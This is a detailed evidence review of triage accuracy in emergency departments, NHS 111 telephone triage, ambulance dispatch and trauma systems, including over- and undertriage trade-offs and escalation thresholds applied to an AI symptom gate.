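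| *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* | Emergency Severity Index | 1,016,816 children | 34% | 58% | 7% |

### Whether one protocol is better than another

Readers cannot tell from the table which protocol is more accurate, because each team defined urgency differently. The 2019 review *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* had the same problem with 66 studies of 33 systems. Its researchers had planned to combine the results but found them too different. Sensitivity for adults who went to intensive care ranged from 0.58 to 0.88. Even within the Manchester system, the share of these adults whom nurses had put in the top level ranged from 21% to 79%.

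Two-thirds of the studies had a high risk of bias, and three-quarters came from a single hospital. In most direct comparisons, the same nurse applied both systems or nurses knew the other system's result, which tends to make the systems look alike. The reviewers, one of whom chairs the Manchester Triage Group, saw no reason to prefer any of the established systems. They knew of no controlled trial that had tested whether triage changes patient outcomes.

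van Wegen, Fransen and colleagues (2025), in *The association between urgency level and hospital admission, mortality and resource utilization*, do prefer one. They compared the Manchester system, the Emergency Severity Index and the Netherlands Triage Standard across 696,518 visits to Dutch emergency departments, and concluded that the Index was best at separating low from high urgency. Their most striking evidence is mortality in the lowest urgency group, which they give as 0.8% for the Index, 6.3% for Manchester and 12.4% for the Dutch standard.

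Those percentages are shares of all in-hospital deaths under each system, not the risk of death for a patient in the lowest group. Dividing the deaths in that group by the number of patients in it gives 0.12% for the Index, 0.37% for Manchester and 0.65% for the Dutch standard. This reduces the gap between the best and worst systems from fifteenfold to about fivefold. The admission figures have a similar flaw. The paper reports 3.9%, 23.1% and 34.3%, but its own counts give about 7%, 20% and 27%.

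The Index still does better on both measures, but that may be partly because nurses using it put only 13% of patients in the lowest group, compared with 29% under Manchester and 39% under the Dutch standard. It is easier to keep sick patients out of a smaller group. Also, only one hospital, with two emergency departments, used the Index. The Manchester results varied so much between hospitals that some of the Index's advantage may be due to that hospital.

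The ranking also depends on which patients count as urgent. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, recalculated the results for patients admitted to intensive or cardiac care. Nurses had put 72% of them in the top two levels under the Dutch standard, about two-thirds under Manchester and 60% under the Index. For patients who died in hospital, the order is reversed in the published counts: 62% under the Index, 60% under Manchester and 55% under the Dutch standard.

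The review *Manchester Triage System* describes a similar reversal in a study of 27,238 patients. An early warning score predicted death within 30 days better than the Manchester system did, but the Manchester system was better at predicting hospital admission, intensive care and the need for life-saving treatment. Death weeks later depends on many things that happen after triage, so it is a poor test of who should have been seen first.

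### Where accuracy is worst

Among the Dutch children, the protocol did worst on the "worried parent" flowchart. Nurses used it for 1,457 children and rated 45% of them as high urgency, though only 6% were. They caught 42% of the urgent cases, no better than the 45% expected from picking the same number of children at random. The flowchart presumably did so poorly because a parent's worry doesn't tell the nurse which signs to look for.

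Urgency was much easier to judge in injured children than in those with medical problems. Urgent injured children were 12 times as likely to get a high rating as other injured children, but for children with medical problems the ratio was only 2.3. The vomiting flowchart had the opposite fault to the "worried parent" flowchart, producing few false alarms but catching only 14% of the roughly 40 urgent children assessed with it.

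Nurses missed half of the urgent cases among babies under three months. This age group also had the highest share of urgent cases, at 14%, compared with 3% of children aged eight and over. *Aspects of triage for infants* describes a study of the Emergency Severity Index in which nurses' ratings were also less consistent for babies under one. Not every study found that triage was worse for the youngest children. In California, undertriage was more common from the age of six upwards, and Zachariasse and colleagues saw no clear decline in triage performance towards the youngest ages.

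Vague complaints cannot be the whole explanation for errors in adults. In the three-hospital study, the "unwell adult" flowchart had a sensitivity below 0.5, but so did the flowcharts for limb problems, abdominal pain and chest pain, and chest pain is a very specific complaint. The difficulty may be that people with and without a heart attack can give the same answers, and only a test can tell them apart.

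The Manchester system also seems to work less well for older people. *Performance of the Manchester triage system in older emergency department patients* (Brouns, Mignot-Evers and colleagues, 2019) compared 7,108 visits by people aged 65 and over with 13,767 by younger adults at one Dutch hospital. Among patients rated "standard", the lowest level that hospital used, doctors admitted 34% of the older patients and 9% of the younger ones.

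Doctors may admit a frail person who lives alone even if they don't think the case is urgent, so counting admissions exaggerates the problem. Deaths are better evidence, although older patients die more often however well nurses triage them. To allow for that, the researchers measured within each age group how well urgency levels separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.71 for older patients and 0.79 for younger ones, with overlapping margins of error. Among older patients, it was 0.66 for medical patients and 0.74 for surgical patients.

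Sax and colleagues found the reverse in California, where people aged 80 and over had a one-third lower risk of undertriage than people under 30, after adjustment for other differences. Their comparison covers everyone in each age group, most of whom were never in danger. Older patients also tend to have more tests, and a level 3 patient who has two kinds of test and no critical treatment counts as correctly triaged. So the finding doesn't show that nurses were better at spotting critical illness in older people.

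Triage errors also varied with patients' race and language. In the same study, Black patients had an 18% higher risk of undertriage than White patients and a 5% higher risk of overtriage. Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, studied children with mental health or behavioural symptoms at 15 American departments. The odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children than for White children, and 31% higher for children whose families preferred Spanish than for those whose families preferred English.

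Hoffmann and colleagues suggest bias and underuse of interpreters as causes, but also note that the standard itself may be skewed. If doctors order fewer tests for one group of patients, a standard that counts tests will make that group look less urgent than it was.

### When the reference standard is wrong

Standards based on later treatment assess the nurse's decision using information she did not have at triage. Suppose a woman arrives with a sudden, severe headache. Under the Emergency Severity Index, the nurse should consider level 2 for severe pain or a high-risk situation, and she assigns it. A scan shows nothing, the pain settles and the woman goes home. Because the patient used only one kind of resource, she counts as overtriaged under the California definitions, although the nurse followed the protocol.

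Hoffmann and colleagues classed 57% of 74,564 visits as overtriage and 8% as undertriage. The handbook for the Index recommends level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others, and nurses gave that level in more than four-fifths of visits. But the hospital data did not record this danger, so a suicidal child with normal vital signs, no severe pain and no emergency medication counted as overtriaged. Suicide or self-injury was the main diagnosis in 23% of visits, so some of the visits classed as overtriage were probably rated correctly, as the researchers acknowledge.

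In the 2025 study, Sax and colleagues in California found the same kind of error when they checked 50 cases by hand. They agreed with the computer's classification for more than 95% of the cases labeled undertriaged or correct, but for fewer than half of those labeled overtriaged. Some of the patients labeled overtriaged were having heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses rightly gave them level 1, and they passed through the department very quickly. The computer classified them as overtriaged because they had not received critical treatment there. The researchers dropped the overtriage category from their analysis.

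Fast care could also make a rating look too low. If a heart attack patient arrived within an hour at the catheter laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked arteries, the computer counted the patient as undertriaged unless the nurse had assigned level 1. Nurses had put only 21% of the 5,929 patients in level 3 or below, yet the computer counted 37% as undertriaged. At least 900 of the patients it counted as undertriaged were therefore at level 2, the second-highest level, and some of them had been treated promptly.

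Missing vital signs tend to hide undertriage and inflate overtriage. Among the Dutch children with medical complaints, staff recorded temperature for 84%, heart rate for 44% and breathing rate for only 30%, and the researchers assumed that unrecorded values were normal. Suppose a nurse gives a feverish child a low urgency level without taking a pulse that is in fact dangerously fast. The standard will probably class the child as non-urgent and the low rating as correct. If she had given the same child a high level, again without taking the pulse, the standard would probably have counted it as overtriage.

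Zachariasse and colleagues made the same assumption and defended it by noting that nurses measured fewer vital signs in patients who turned out not to be urgent. That defence is partly circular, because abnormal vital signs were one criterion for the top category, and patients could meet it only if someone had measured their vital signs. Hoffmann and colleagues instead excluded the 5% of visits with no recorded heart rate or breathing rate, so they didn't need the assumption, but their results leave out those patients.

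Researchers can measure triage accuracy without relying on later treatment by using written cases with agreed answers. Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, gave 69 Swiss nurses the 30 practice cases from the Index's own handbook. The nurses rated 60% correctly, 27% too low and 14% too high, so undertriage was about twice as common as overtriage. One reason is that 12 of the 30 cases belonged in the two most urgent levels, a far larger share than on an ordinary day at a hospital, which gave the nurses more chances to rate a case too low.

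The nurses also agreed with one another much more than they agreed with the handbook. Their agreement score was 0.78, where 1 is perfect, and 78% of them felt confident in their answers. Yet only one of the 69 correctly assigned level 1 to a patient with chronic lung disease, breathlessness and a fever. High agreement among nurses is therefore weak evidence that a protocol is accurate, because they can all make the same mistake.

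## How often telephone protocols get urgency wrong, and what a second check by a clinician changes

Telephone triage gives most callers a safe urgency rating, but it more often rates callers too low when they are seriously ill. In England, a clinician calls back about half of the people who ring NHS 111 and reassesses them, usually giving a lower urgency than the call handler did. This second check removes many false alarms, but clinicians also rate more real emergencies too low than call handlers do, and their ratings vary widely from one to another.

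### What the reviews count as safe

The most quoted figures come from *Safety of telephone triage in out-of-hours care* (Huibers, Smits and colleagues, 2011), a review of studies published between 1989 and 2009. Triage was safe for 97% of 4,934 ordinary callers in ten studies, and for 89% of 1,266 highly urgent callers in five studies. In ten more studies, people posing as patients called with a highly urgent problem. Staff handled 46% of those calls safely, with results ranging from 9% to 100%.

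The reviewers counted a decision as unsafe only if it set the urgency too low, so a line that sent every caller to hospital would have scored 100%. The 97% is also weak evidence of how well the line handles emergencies, because few callers have one.

The gap between 89% and 46% is partly due to how the studies were done. Researchers who invent a case settle on a clear-cut right answer beforehand, so they can easily spot a mistake. The ten studies include the Dutch test calls by Derkx and colleagues, in which callers gave key facts only if asked. Experts usually judge real calls afterwards, when many cases that sounded alarming have turned out to be minor, so a low urgency rating looks reasonable. Huibers and colleagues think studies of real patients are the most valid, though they grant that test calls may measure performance more objectively. They had too few studies to compare settings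 or types of staff, so none of the three figures measures the accuracy of a particular protocol.

Newer reviews have not produced a firmer number. Burns, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and effectiveness of remote pre-hospital triage for appropriate emergency department attendances*, screened 10,687 records for the Irish government and kept 14 studies, 11 of them about general triage services. Undertriage in those services ranged from 1.6% to 13.1%. For the low figure, doctors saw callers within six hours and judged that 1.6% had needed an ambulance. The high figure comes from a study that found undertriage of 8.7% one day after the call, 10.6% after three days and 13.1% after seven. Longer follow-up detects slow-moving emergencies, but it also includes illnesses that began or worsened after the call.

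Results were worse for single dangerous conditions. In two of the studies, triage missed 27% of strokes and 22% of acute heart cases. The reviewers rated all the evidence as very low certainty. They found only weak and mixed evidence that telephone triage is safe, but did not conclude that it is unsafe.

*Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* (Nguyen, Meczner and colleagues, 2022) gives higher figures for telephone triage in primary care, with undertriage of 10–19% and overtriage of 13–19%. Their search was not systematic, and some of the team worked for companies that sell digital triage tools.

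Researchers seldom agree on what they are measuring. Poots, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and 'best-fit' framework synthesis of contributory factors*, found 96 studies of telephone triage safety in primary care, and 29 of them never defined safety. Only five used records of actual harm, and only two concentrated on staff without clinical training, even though such staff answer most calls to NHS 111. Deaths are rare after triage calls, but Poots and colleagues repeat a warning that they would be rare even if the triage were poor, because most callers have minor illnesses.

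### How the English system works

The call handler makes the first assessment using NHS Pathways. According to *An analysis of NHS 111 demand for primary care services*, the handler asks questions until they reach a symptom of a condition that they cannot safely rule out, and that symptom sets the level of care. This tends to make ratings cautious, because a vague answer does not rule anything out.

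*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025) reports where callers are sent. About 24% go straight to emergency care, 15% get self-care advice, and 8% go to a service such as a GP, dentist or pharmacist. About half are referred to a local urgent care provider, where a clinician, typically a nurse, calls them back. For this second assessment, the providers in the study used Odyssey, the same program that puzzled the nurses in Murdoch's recordings. The clinician then chooses one of seven levels, from emergency down to self-care.

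*Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery* (Sexton, Atherton and colleagues, 2023) compared call handlers' and clinicians' urgency ratings for 98,946 calls between April 2019 and October 2020. Clinicians lowered the urgency in 74% of the calls, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. When the handler's rating was "care within 1 hour", clinicians lowered it 92% of the time, and in 17% of those calls they lowered it to self-care.

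Clinicians also made large upgrades. Of 11,263 callers whom handlers had rated as needing care within 24 hours, clinicians moved 9% to two hours or less. Upgrades were most likely for chest pain and breathlessness, and downgrades for earache and dizziness. The researchers took the upgrades as a sign that handlers sometimes miss life-threatening problems.

Some of the downgrading was bound to happen because handlers had rated 71% of these callers as needing care within two hours, which is near the top of the scale and left those ratings little room to rise. NHS Pathways and Odyssey also use different levels, which the researchers had to match by hand, so a few of the changes may come from the matching. A changed rating shows only that the two assessments differed, and the team needed to know what happened to the callers to find out which was right.

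### What happened to the callers

In the 2025 study, Sexton and colleagues linked the same 98,946 calls to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's assessment. In that time, 21% of the patients went to an emergency department, were admitted to a hospital ward, or both. The table compares the two ratings against emergency department visits. The sensitivity and specificity at two hours are calculated from the published counts.

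| | Call handler | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| **Rated as needing care within 2 hours** | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| **Of those, went to an emergency department** | 14,616 | 9,188 |
| **Positive predictive value at 2 hours** | 21% | 46% |
| **Specificity at 2 hours** | 30% | 87% |
| **Sensitivity at 2 hours** | 78% | 49% |
| **Sensitivity at 6 hours** | 93.5% | 80.4% |

At the two-hour threshold, the clinicians' ratings had about 45,000 fewer false alarms than the handlers' but about 5,400 more misses, or roughly eight false alarms avoided for every extra miss. Hospital admissions show the same pattern. The share of two-hour ratings that ended in admission rose from 9% for handlers to 18% for clinicians, while sensitivity at the six-hour threshold fell from 94.1% to 81.5%.

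Many of those "misses" were probably harmless, since two-thirds of the people who went to an emergency department went home without being admitted. A better test is the urgency that hospital staff assigned to patients on arrival. They rated 3,003 patients as needing very urgent care or immediate resuscitation. Handlers had rated 52.5% of these patients as needing care within an hour, compared with 23.2% for clinicians. Clinicians had rated 493 as not needing care within six hours, compared with 159 for handlers. They had given 202 the lowest rating, self-care or no urgency, compared with seven for handlers.

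Clinicians were better than handlers at recognizing less urgent cases. Hospital staff gave 6,182 patients one of the two lowest urgency levels. Clinicians had rated 24.6% of these patients as fit to wait for same-day care or longer, while handlers had done so for only 7.6%.

Hospital ratings are an imperfect standard, as the emergency department studies show, and some patients got worse between the call and the hospital. But worsening cannot explain why handlers, who rated the same patients before clinicians did, rated them as more urgent. Handlers did better with very sick callers largely because they gave so many people high ratings. They put about 37% of all callers in the one-hour group, so a very sick caller was only 1.4 times as likely as the average caller to be in it. Clinicians put about 6% of callers at one-hour urgency or higher, and a very sick caller was about four times as likely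 as the average caller to be among them.

Clinicians seem to tell callers apart better than handlers do, but they also set a higher threshold for calling someone urgent. The handlers' two-hour threshold and the clinicians' six-hour threshold caught about the same share of people who went on to an emergency department, 78% and 80%. But handlers put 71% of callers above their threshold, while the typical clinician in the 2023 data put 55% above the six-hour threshold. The lost sensitivity therefore comes more from where clinicians set the threshold than from poor judgment, and a service could in principle keep their judgment and lower the threshold.

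Sexton and colleagues conclude that clinicians generally lower ratings without risking patients' safety. They counted 1,725 calls, or 1.7%, as possible undertriage, where the clinician chose a level below "within 6 hours" and the patient then got one of the top two hospital ratings or was admitted to a ward within a day. But the rate was 16% among patients who got one of the top two hospital ratings and 19% among those admitted.

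Not all of these were real errors. Of the admitted patients whom clinicians had rated low, 63% left hospital within a day, and a few had come in for planned treatment. The same researchers advise against using the handlers' triage on its own, because it has low specificity and would send too many people to hospitals and ambulance services.

### How much depends on the clinician

All the clinicians in the 2023 study used the same program, but a quarter of them rated fewer than 38% of their callers as needing care within six hours, while another quarter gave that rating to more than 70%. Sexton and colleagues found that the clinician was by far the strongest predictor of an urgent rating, after adjusting for the patient's age, sex, main symptom and neighbourhood, and for the day and time of the call.

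The odds ratio between clinicians at the top and bottom of the middle 95% was 55. A gap that large would exist, for example, if one clinician rated 88% of callers as urgent and another rated 12% of similar callers as urgent.

Possible undertriage varied in the same way. In the 2025 study, the odds of a low rating followed by hospital admission were about 16 times as high for clinicians at one end of the range as for those at the other. The odds of a low rating followed by one of the top two hospital ratings were about eight times as high. The odds also differed by employer, and were five to seven times as high at one of the three providers as at another, although all three had a similar mix of staff.

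Providers did not assign calls to clinicians at random, so a nurse who usually took harder calls could look careless or cautious without being either. The researchers also had no information about each clinician's training or experience, only the number of calls each had handled. More practice with the program brought no obvious benefit. Clinicians who had handled more than 2,500 calls had higher odds of possible undertriage than those who had handled 1,000 to 1,800, although the overall pattern across the call-count groups could be due to chance.

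The evidence for lost consistency covers only the clinicians, because neither study measured how much the call handlers varied. The handlers follow a script and have little discretion, so they probably vary less than the clinicians do.

The odds of a low rating followed by admission also varied with time of day and length of call. They were 71% higher for calls assessed between midnight and 6am than for afternoon calls, and 66% higher for calls of under five minutes than for calls of ten to fifteen minutes. When the researchers used the hospital's urgency rating as the test instead of admission, the night-time increase was smaller and could have been due to chance, and the shortest calls were no more likely to have been rated too low than average-length ones.

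Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians may leave questions unanswered in short calls. But Odyssey recommends an emergency response when a nurse skips one of its most serious questions, so skipping one should raise the urgency rating. The study recorded the level the clinician chose, which may differ from the program's recommendation. In some short calls, the clinician may have decided early and overruled the program, but the published data can't show how often this happened.

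### The person or the program

When an urgent care clinician in England calls a patient back, both the person assessing the patient and the software change, so the two Sexton studies cannot separate their effects. A study of children's calls comes closer to separating them, because clinical advisers inside NHS 111 also use NHS Pathways, but can depart from it. In *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025) analysed 972,221 calls about children under 16 in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. About a quarter of the calls involved a clinician.

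| Advice given | Clinician involved | Call handler only |
|---|---|---|
| **Care at home** | 31% | 0.9% |
| **GP or other primary care** | 45% | 73% |
| **Emergency department** | 8.4% | 9.7% |
| **Ambulance** | 2.4% | 5.3% |

The remaining callers hung up before getting a recommendation or went to other services. The contrast at the top of the table suggests that much of the downgrading comes from the clinician and would happen with any software. In a study that the same researchers cite, GPs reviewing NHS 111 calls downgraded 73% of emergency department referrals. More training among clinicians may also reduce overtriage. In one study from the Irish review, overtriage of callers aged 30 and over with abdominal pain was 2.4% when GPs led the triage and 9.5% when nurses did.

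The results for children look more reassuring than those from the urgent care providers. Families told to stay at home were less likely to go to an emergency department if the advice came from a clinician rather than a handler. Among the children whose families went anyway, those advised by a clinician were not clearly more likely to need admission. Their odds were 1.2 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.8 to 1.8, so a substantial increase is possible. Children whom clinicians sent to an emergency department were more likely to need admission than those whom handlers sent.

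These comparisons show how often a given piece of advice was right, but not what share of all the sick children each group caught. Clinicians advised home care for 80,395 children and handlers did so for 6,774, so the same error rate would mean nearly 12 times as many errors by clinicians. The two groups of callers also differed, because handlers pass calls to clinicians when they are complex or need a clinical opinion.

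### Callers act on the advice

All of these comparisons measure the accuracy of advice by what patients did after hearing it. If a clinician tells a man with chest pain to go to hospital at once and he goes, the urgency rating counts as correct. Had the clinician told him to see his GP in the morning, he might have stayed in bed, and that rating would also have counted as correct because there was no hospital visit on record.

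Patients follow telephone advice often enough that errors in urgency affect where they seek care, though some ignore it, which further distorts who goes to emergency departments. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* (Lewis, Stone and colleagues, 2021) followed 3.6 million calls about adults in Yorkshire and the Humber. About 69% of patients whom NHS 111 sent an ambulance or told to go to an emergency department arrived at one within 48 hours, as did 11% of those it directed elsewhere or told to stay at home.

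Hospitals admitted 16% of the patients who made their own way to an emergency department on NHS 111's advice, and 37% of those who went after being advised to see a GP or look after themselves. Huibers and colleagues describe an older study of NHS Direct that found a similar pattern, in which hospitals admitted 21% of the patients the service had not referred and 12% of those it had.

These figures probably arise because people who go to hospital against advice are a small and unusually sick group, not because callers would do better to do the opposite of what they are told. Some had got worse, and others had seen a GP who sent them on, which is how the system is meant to work. The sickest callers also tended to go by ambulance, and hospitals admitted half of those who arrived that way. Lewis and colleagues describe many hundreds of thousands of calls a year as mis-triaged, but they had no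 GP records and could not tell which patients a doctor had sent.

*To what extent do callers follow the advice given* (Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues, 2022) found that callers in London followed NHS 111's advice in 49% of the calls where this could be judged. The share was 81% for advice to stay at home and 43% for advice to go to an emergency department. Two-thirds of the records contained no advice, so the true figures could be quite different.

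In England's two-step system, the effect of advice makes the clinicians look more accurate, because theirs was the last rating before most patients decided what to do. A patient whom the handler rated high and the clinician rated low would often stay at home, which made the handler's rating look like a false alarm and the clinician's look right. A patient whom the handler rated low and the clinician rated high would often go to hospital, which made the handler's rating look like a miss. Some of the rise in positive predictive value from 21% to 46% must come from this. The fall in sensitivity is probably larger than it looks, because sick patients who stayed at home on a clinician's advice were counted as misses only if they reached hospital within a day.

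How the advice is given also matters. Sexton, Dale and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring two-step and one-step urgent care telephone triage*, interviewed 25 patients and carers, 18 of whom had used the two-step system in England. Several found the call handler's questions rigid, and one man compared the experience to "talking to a computer basically". Some said a nurse's reassurance had persuaded them to stay at home when they might otherwise have sought more care. Such reassurance lowers hospital attendance whether or not the nurse has judged the urgency correctly.

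The interviews also show that patients lose time waiting for the second call and then explaining everything again, which accuracy figures don't measure. A clinician referred one woman to the ambulance service, which sent her back to the start of the NHS 111 process. She later needed admission to hospital.

The 98,946 also leave out everyone who never reached a clinician, including callers whom handlers sent straight to an ambulance or an emergency department and those who got self-care advice and no call back. The handlers' sensitivity of 93.5% therefore describes only the middle half of callers. It excludes both the emergencies that handlers recognised at once and the sick people they told to stay at home. *Emergency department attendance by callers to NHS111 who end the call* (Pilbery, Lewis and Simpson, 2026) reports that people abandon nearly 18% of the 20.6 million calls made each year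 before they reach an adviser.

The logs of an AI gate would have the same gaps. If the gate tells a user that their symptoms can wait, and the user never comes back, the developer cannot tell a correct rating from a missed emergency. The developer also cannot judge a human reviewer fairly from only the cases the gate passed on. A sounder method is to have a clinician rate a random sample of all users without seeing the gate's decisions, and then follow up every user in the sample, including those told to stay at home.

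## Why protocols are set to overtriage, and what that costs

Designers set triage protocols to overtriage because a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless escalation. The ratio of those harms determines how many false alarms are worth accepting. The number that actually occur depends largely on how rare emergencies are. Trauma services have set explicit targets for both overtriage and undertriage, but they almost never meet the undertriage target.

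### The escalation threshold

When clinicians reassessed NHS 111 calls, they avoided about eight false alarms for every extra miss. This improved triage only if a miss is less than about eight times as bad as a false alarm.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single case. Let p be the probability that a caller has an emergency, C_over the cost of a needless escalation and C_under the cost of a missed emergency, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing extra. Escalating is a mistake only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over. Not escalating has an expected cost of p × C_under. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when

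p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over

which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

If one miss is as bad as 19 needless escalations, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%. A caller with a 6% chance of an emergency should get an ambulance, even though 94 out of 100 such callers won't need one. If a miss were only as bad as one needless escalation, the threshold would be 50%.

Designers can apply the same test to each rule in a protocol. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* examined three years of decisions at a Swiss hospital about when to call the full trauma team. One rule required calling the team for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident they had been in. Dropping it would have avoided 257 false alarms and missed another eight severely injured patients, or about 32 false alarms avoided per extra miss. Another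 rule required calling the team for anyone who scored below 14 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unresponsive) to 15 (fully alert). Lowering that cutoff to 9 would have avoided 28 false alarms and missed another nine patients, or about three false alarms avoided per extra miss. A hospital that considers a miss as bad as 19 false alarms should drop the accident rule and keep the coma cutoff at 14.

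### Rare emergencies produce mostly false alarms

Suppose a protocol has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which is better than almost any result in the triage studies so far. The table shows how it would classify 100,000 cases as emergencies become rarer.

| Emergencies | Caught | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **16,600 (16.6%)** | 15,770 | 4,170 | 79% |
| **1,000 (1%)** | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
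| **100 (0.1%)** | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |

An AI gate in a general-purpose assistant probably belongs near the bottom of this table, since most of what people type is harmless. In a million conversations with 1,000 emergencies, a gate this accurate would catch 950 and raise 49,950 false alarms. Its developer might not expect so many false alarms, because on a test set in which half the cases were emergencies, the same gate would have a positive predictive value of 95%.

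In the bottom row, an alarm raises the probability of an emergency from 0.1% to 1.9%. That is below the 5% threshold that applies when a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms, so the gate should not call an ambulance on that alarm alone. It would need a specificity of about 98.2% for its alarms to reach the threshold. The gate could instead use a milder response, such as asking the user one more question. If asking is a thousandth as bad as a miss, the threshold for asking is only 0.1%, and an alarm at 1.9% easily justifies it.

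American trauma experts changed how they choose rules because of this effect. Newgard, Fischer and colleagues (2022) explain in *National guideline for the field triage of injured patients* that the 2011 guideline included a new sign only if at least 20% of the patients who had it were seriously injured. That percentage depends on how common serious injury is in the group studied. The 2021 panel instead used the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a sign is among seriously injured patients than among others, and generally required a ratio of at least two.

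When urgent cases are moderately rare, most ambulances sent with lights and sirens can end up going to non-urgent patients. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen et al., 2023) checked 6,416 dispatches around Tampere, Finland, against what crews found and did on arrival. Only 13% were truly urgent. The rule-based software sent 85% of the urgent dispatches with lights and sirens, and its specificity was 71%. Of the 2,341 crews sent with lights and sirens, 29% reached an urgent patient.

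Salminen and colleagues were alarmed that most categories of call had a predictive value of 50% or less, because "a guess could be as accurate". But picking calls at random would have found an urgent patient only 13% of the time, and the software more than doubled those odds.

They also criticised the category "unspecific symptoms", which is for callers who are not with the patient or cannot reach them. The software always sends an ambulance with lights and sirens to these calls, and only 12% were urgent. But at a ratio of 19 to 1, 12% is well above the threshold. The researchers suggest adding a non-urgent option, but whether the category needs one depends on how bad they think a miss is.

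### The same dispatchers with two protocols

The wording of a protocol can shift the balance between the two errors even when the staff stay the same. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* (Torlén, Kurland and colleagues, 2017) tested 53 Swedish call-takers on 26 simulated emergency calls each. They used the Medical Index, the protocol then in use in most of Sweden, for 13 calls and a new prototype called RETTS-A for the other 13. Trained actors played the callers, using scripts based on real recordings. Eight experts had agreed on the right level for every script under each protocol. The analysis covered 1,293 calls.

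| | Medical Index | RETTS-A |
|---|---|---|
| **Urgency levels** | 3 | 4 |
| **Correct level** | 55% | 48% |
| **Overtriaged** | 37.9% | 28.6% |
| **Undertriaged** | 6.3% | 23.4% |
| **Sensitivity for the top level** | 82.6% | 54.0% |
| **Specificity for the top level** | 59.0% | 83.6% |

RETTS-A reduced overtriage by 9 percentage points but raised undertriage by 17. For each call that staff using it no longer rated too high, they rated nearly two more too low, which is a bad trade unless overtriage is the worse error.

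The comparison was unfair to RETTS-A. The call-takers had a median of seven years' experience at the dispatch service and had all trained on the Medical Index, but they learned RETTS-A from written material and a 30-minute session. RETTS-A also uses medical terms meant for clinicians, and only eight of the 53 call-takers were nurses. Finally, RETTS-A has four levels and the Medical Index has three, which gave staff more ways to be wrong with RETTS-A.

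The top levels did not mean the same thing either. The published percentages imply that the experts put about 31% of the Medical Index calls in its top level, but only about 16% of the RETTS-A calls. When Torlén and colleagues merged the top two RETTS-A levels, its sensitivity rose to 78.9% and its overall accuracy to 66%, higher than the Medical Index. But the merged level covered about 69% of calls by the experts' ratings, so it would have been little help to a dispatcher deciding which ambulance to send first.

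### Targets that trauma services set and miss

Ambulance crews have to decide whether to take an injured patient to a specialist trauma centre, which may mean driving past a nearer hospital. According to Newgard and colleagues, the American targets are for at most 5% of seriously injured patients to end up at other hospitals (undertriage) and at most 35% of patients with lesser injuries to go to a trauma centre (overtriage). They prioritise limiting undertriage because it raises the risk of death. A landmark study they cite found that deaths in hospital were 20% lower among seriously injured adults treated at top-level trauma centres than among those treated elsewhere.

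Services usually meet the target for overtriage but miss the one for undertriage. A review that Newgard and colleagues cite found overtriage of 12% to 31% and undertriage of 14% to 34%. About half of seriously injured older Americans are treated outside trauma centres. The Dutch limit for undertriage is 10%, but *The impact of the Trauma Triage App on pre-hospital trauma triage* reports an average of 31.4% in 2016. According to *Development and external validation of a novel prediction model*, no trauma system that includes all of a region's hospitals has met the American or the Dutch limit.

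The targets may be out of reach for any checklist. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)*, applied 22 checklists and scores to the records of 2,607 injured adults in England, and none met the American targets. The most sensitive, which the team had designed, identified 72% of major trauma patients with a specificity of 76%. The researchers blame the lack of tests at the roadside and how early crews see injuries.

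In that study, 3.1% of the injured patients had major trauma. A checklist that barely met the American targets there would catch 95% of those with major trauma, but about 92% of the patients it sent to trauma centres would not have it.

Trauma centres in Ontario also receive many patients with minor injuries. *Triage Accuracy and the 2015 Field Trauma Triage Criteria Update* (Tillmann, Nathens and colleagues, 2026) reports overtriage of 12.3% among 281,268 injured adults, well below the American limit. Yet 52.9% of the patients who went directly to a trauma centre had minor injuries with no high-risk features. Undertriage was 63.5%, so nearly two-thirds of severely injured patients went to another hospital first.

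English crews also lean towards undertriage. In *The accuracy of prehospital triage decisions in English trauma networks*, Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2024) found that crews took 46.7% of major trauma patients to a trauma centre with a call ahead to alert its staff. The share was 67% for the London service and 26% for the South Western service. Overall specificity was 94.5%. If London crews had treated every optional item on their checklist as a reason to go to a trauma centre, they would have identified 87% of major trauma patients, but specificity would have fallen to 29%.

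These services are not necessarily performing badly. Fuller and colleagues argue in both studies that the American targets would cost too much for the benefit they bring, and that high specificity should come first. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria* reports that in 2014 the American College of Surgeons lowered its recommended range for overtriage from 30–50% to 25–35%.

### Putting a price on a miss

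Setting a triage threshold means deciding how bad it is to miss a severely injured patient, and health economists try to make that judgment explicit. In *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries*, Pollard, Fuller and colleagues (2022) simulated injured patients in England under nine possible triage tools. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The English health service normally pays up to £20,000 for each of these years, and sometimes up to £30,000.

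When a life year was valued at £20,000, the best tool had a sensitivity of 28% and a specificity of 89%. At £30,000, the best tool had a sensitivity of 87.5% and a specificity of 63%. For every 100,000 injured patients, the more sensitive tool sent an additional 3,558 severely injured patients to trauma centres, along with 22,493 others who did not need to be there, or about six for each severely injured patient. Raising the value of a life year by £10,000 was enough to make this worthwhile.

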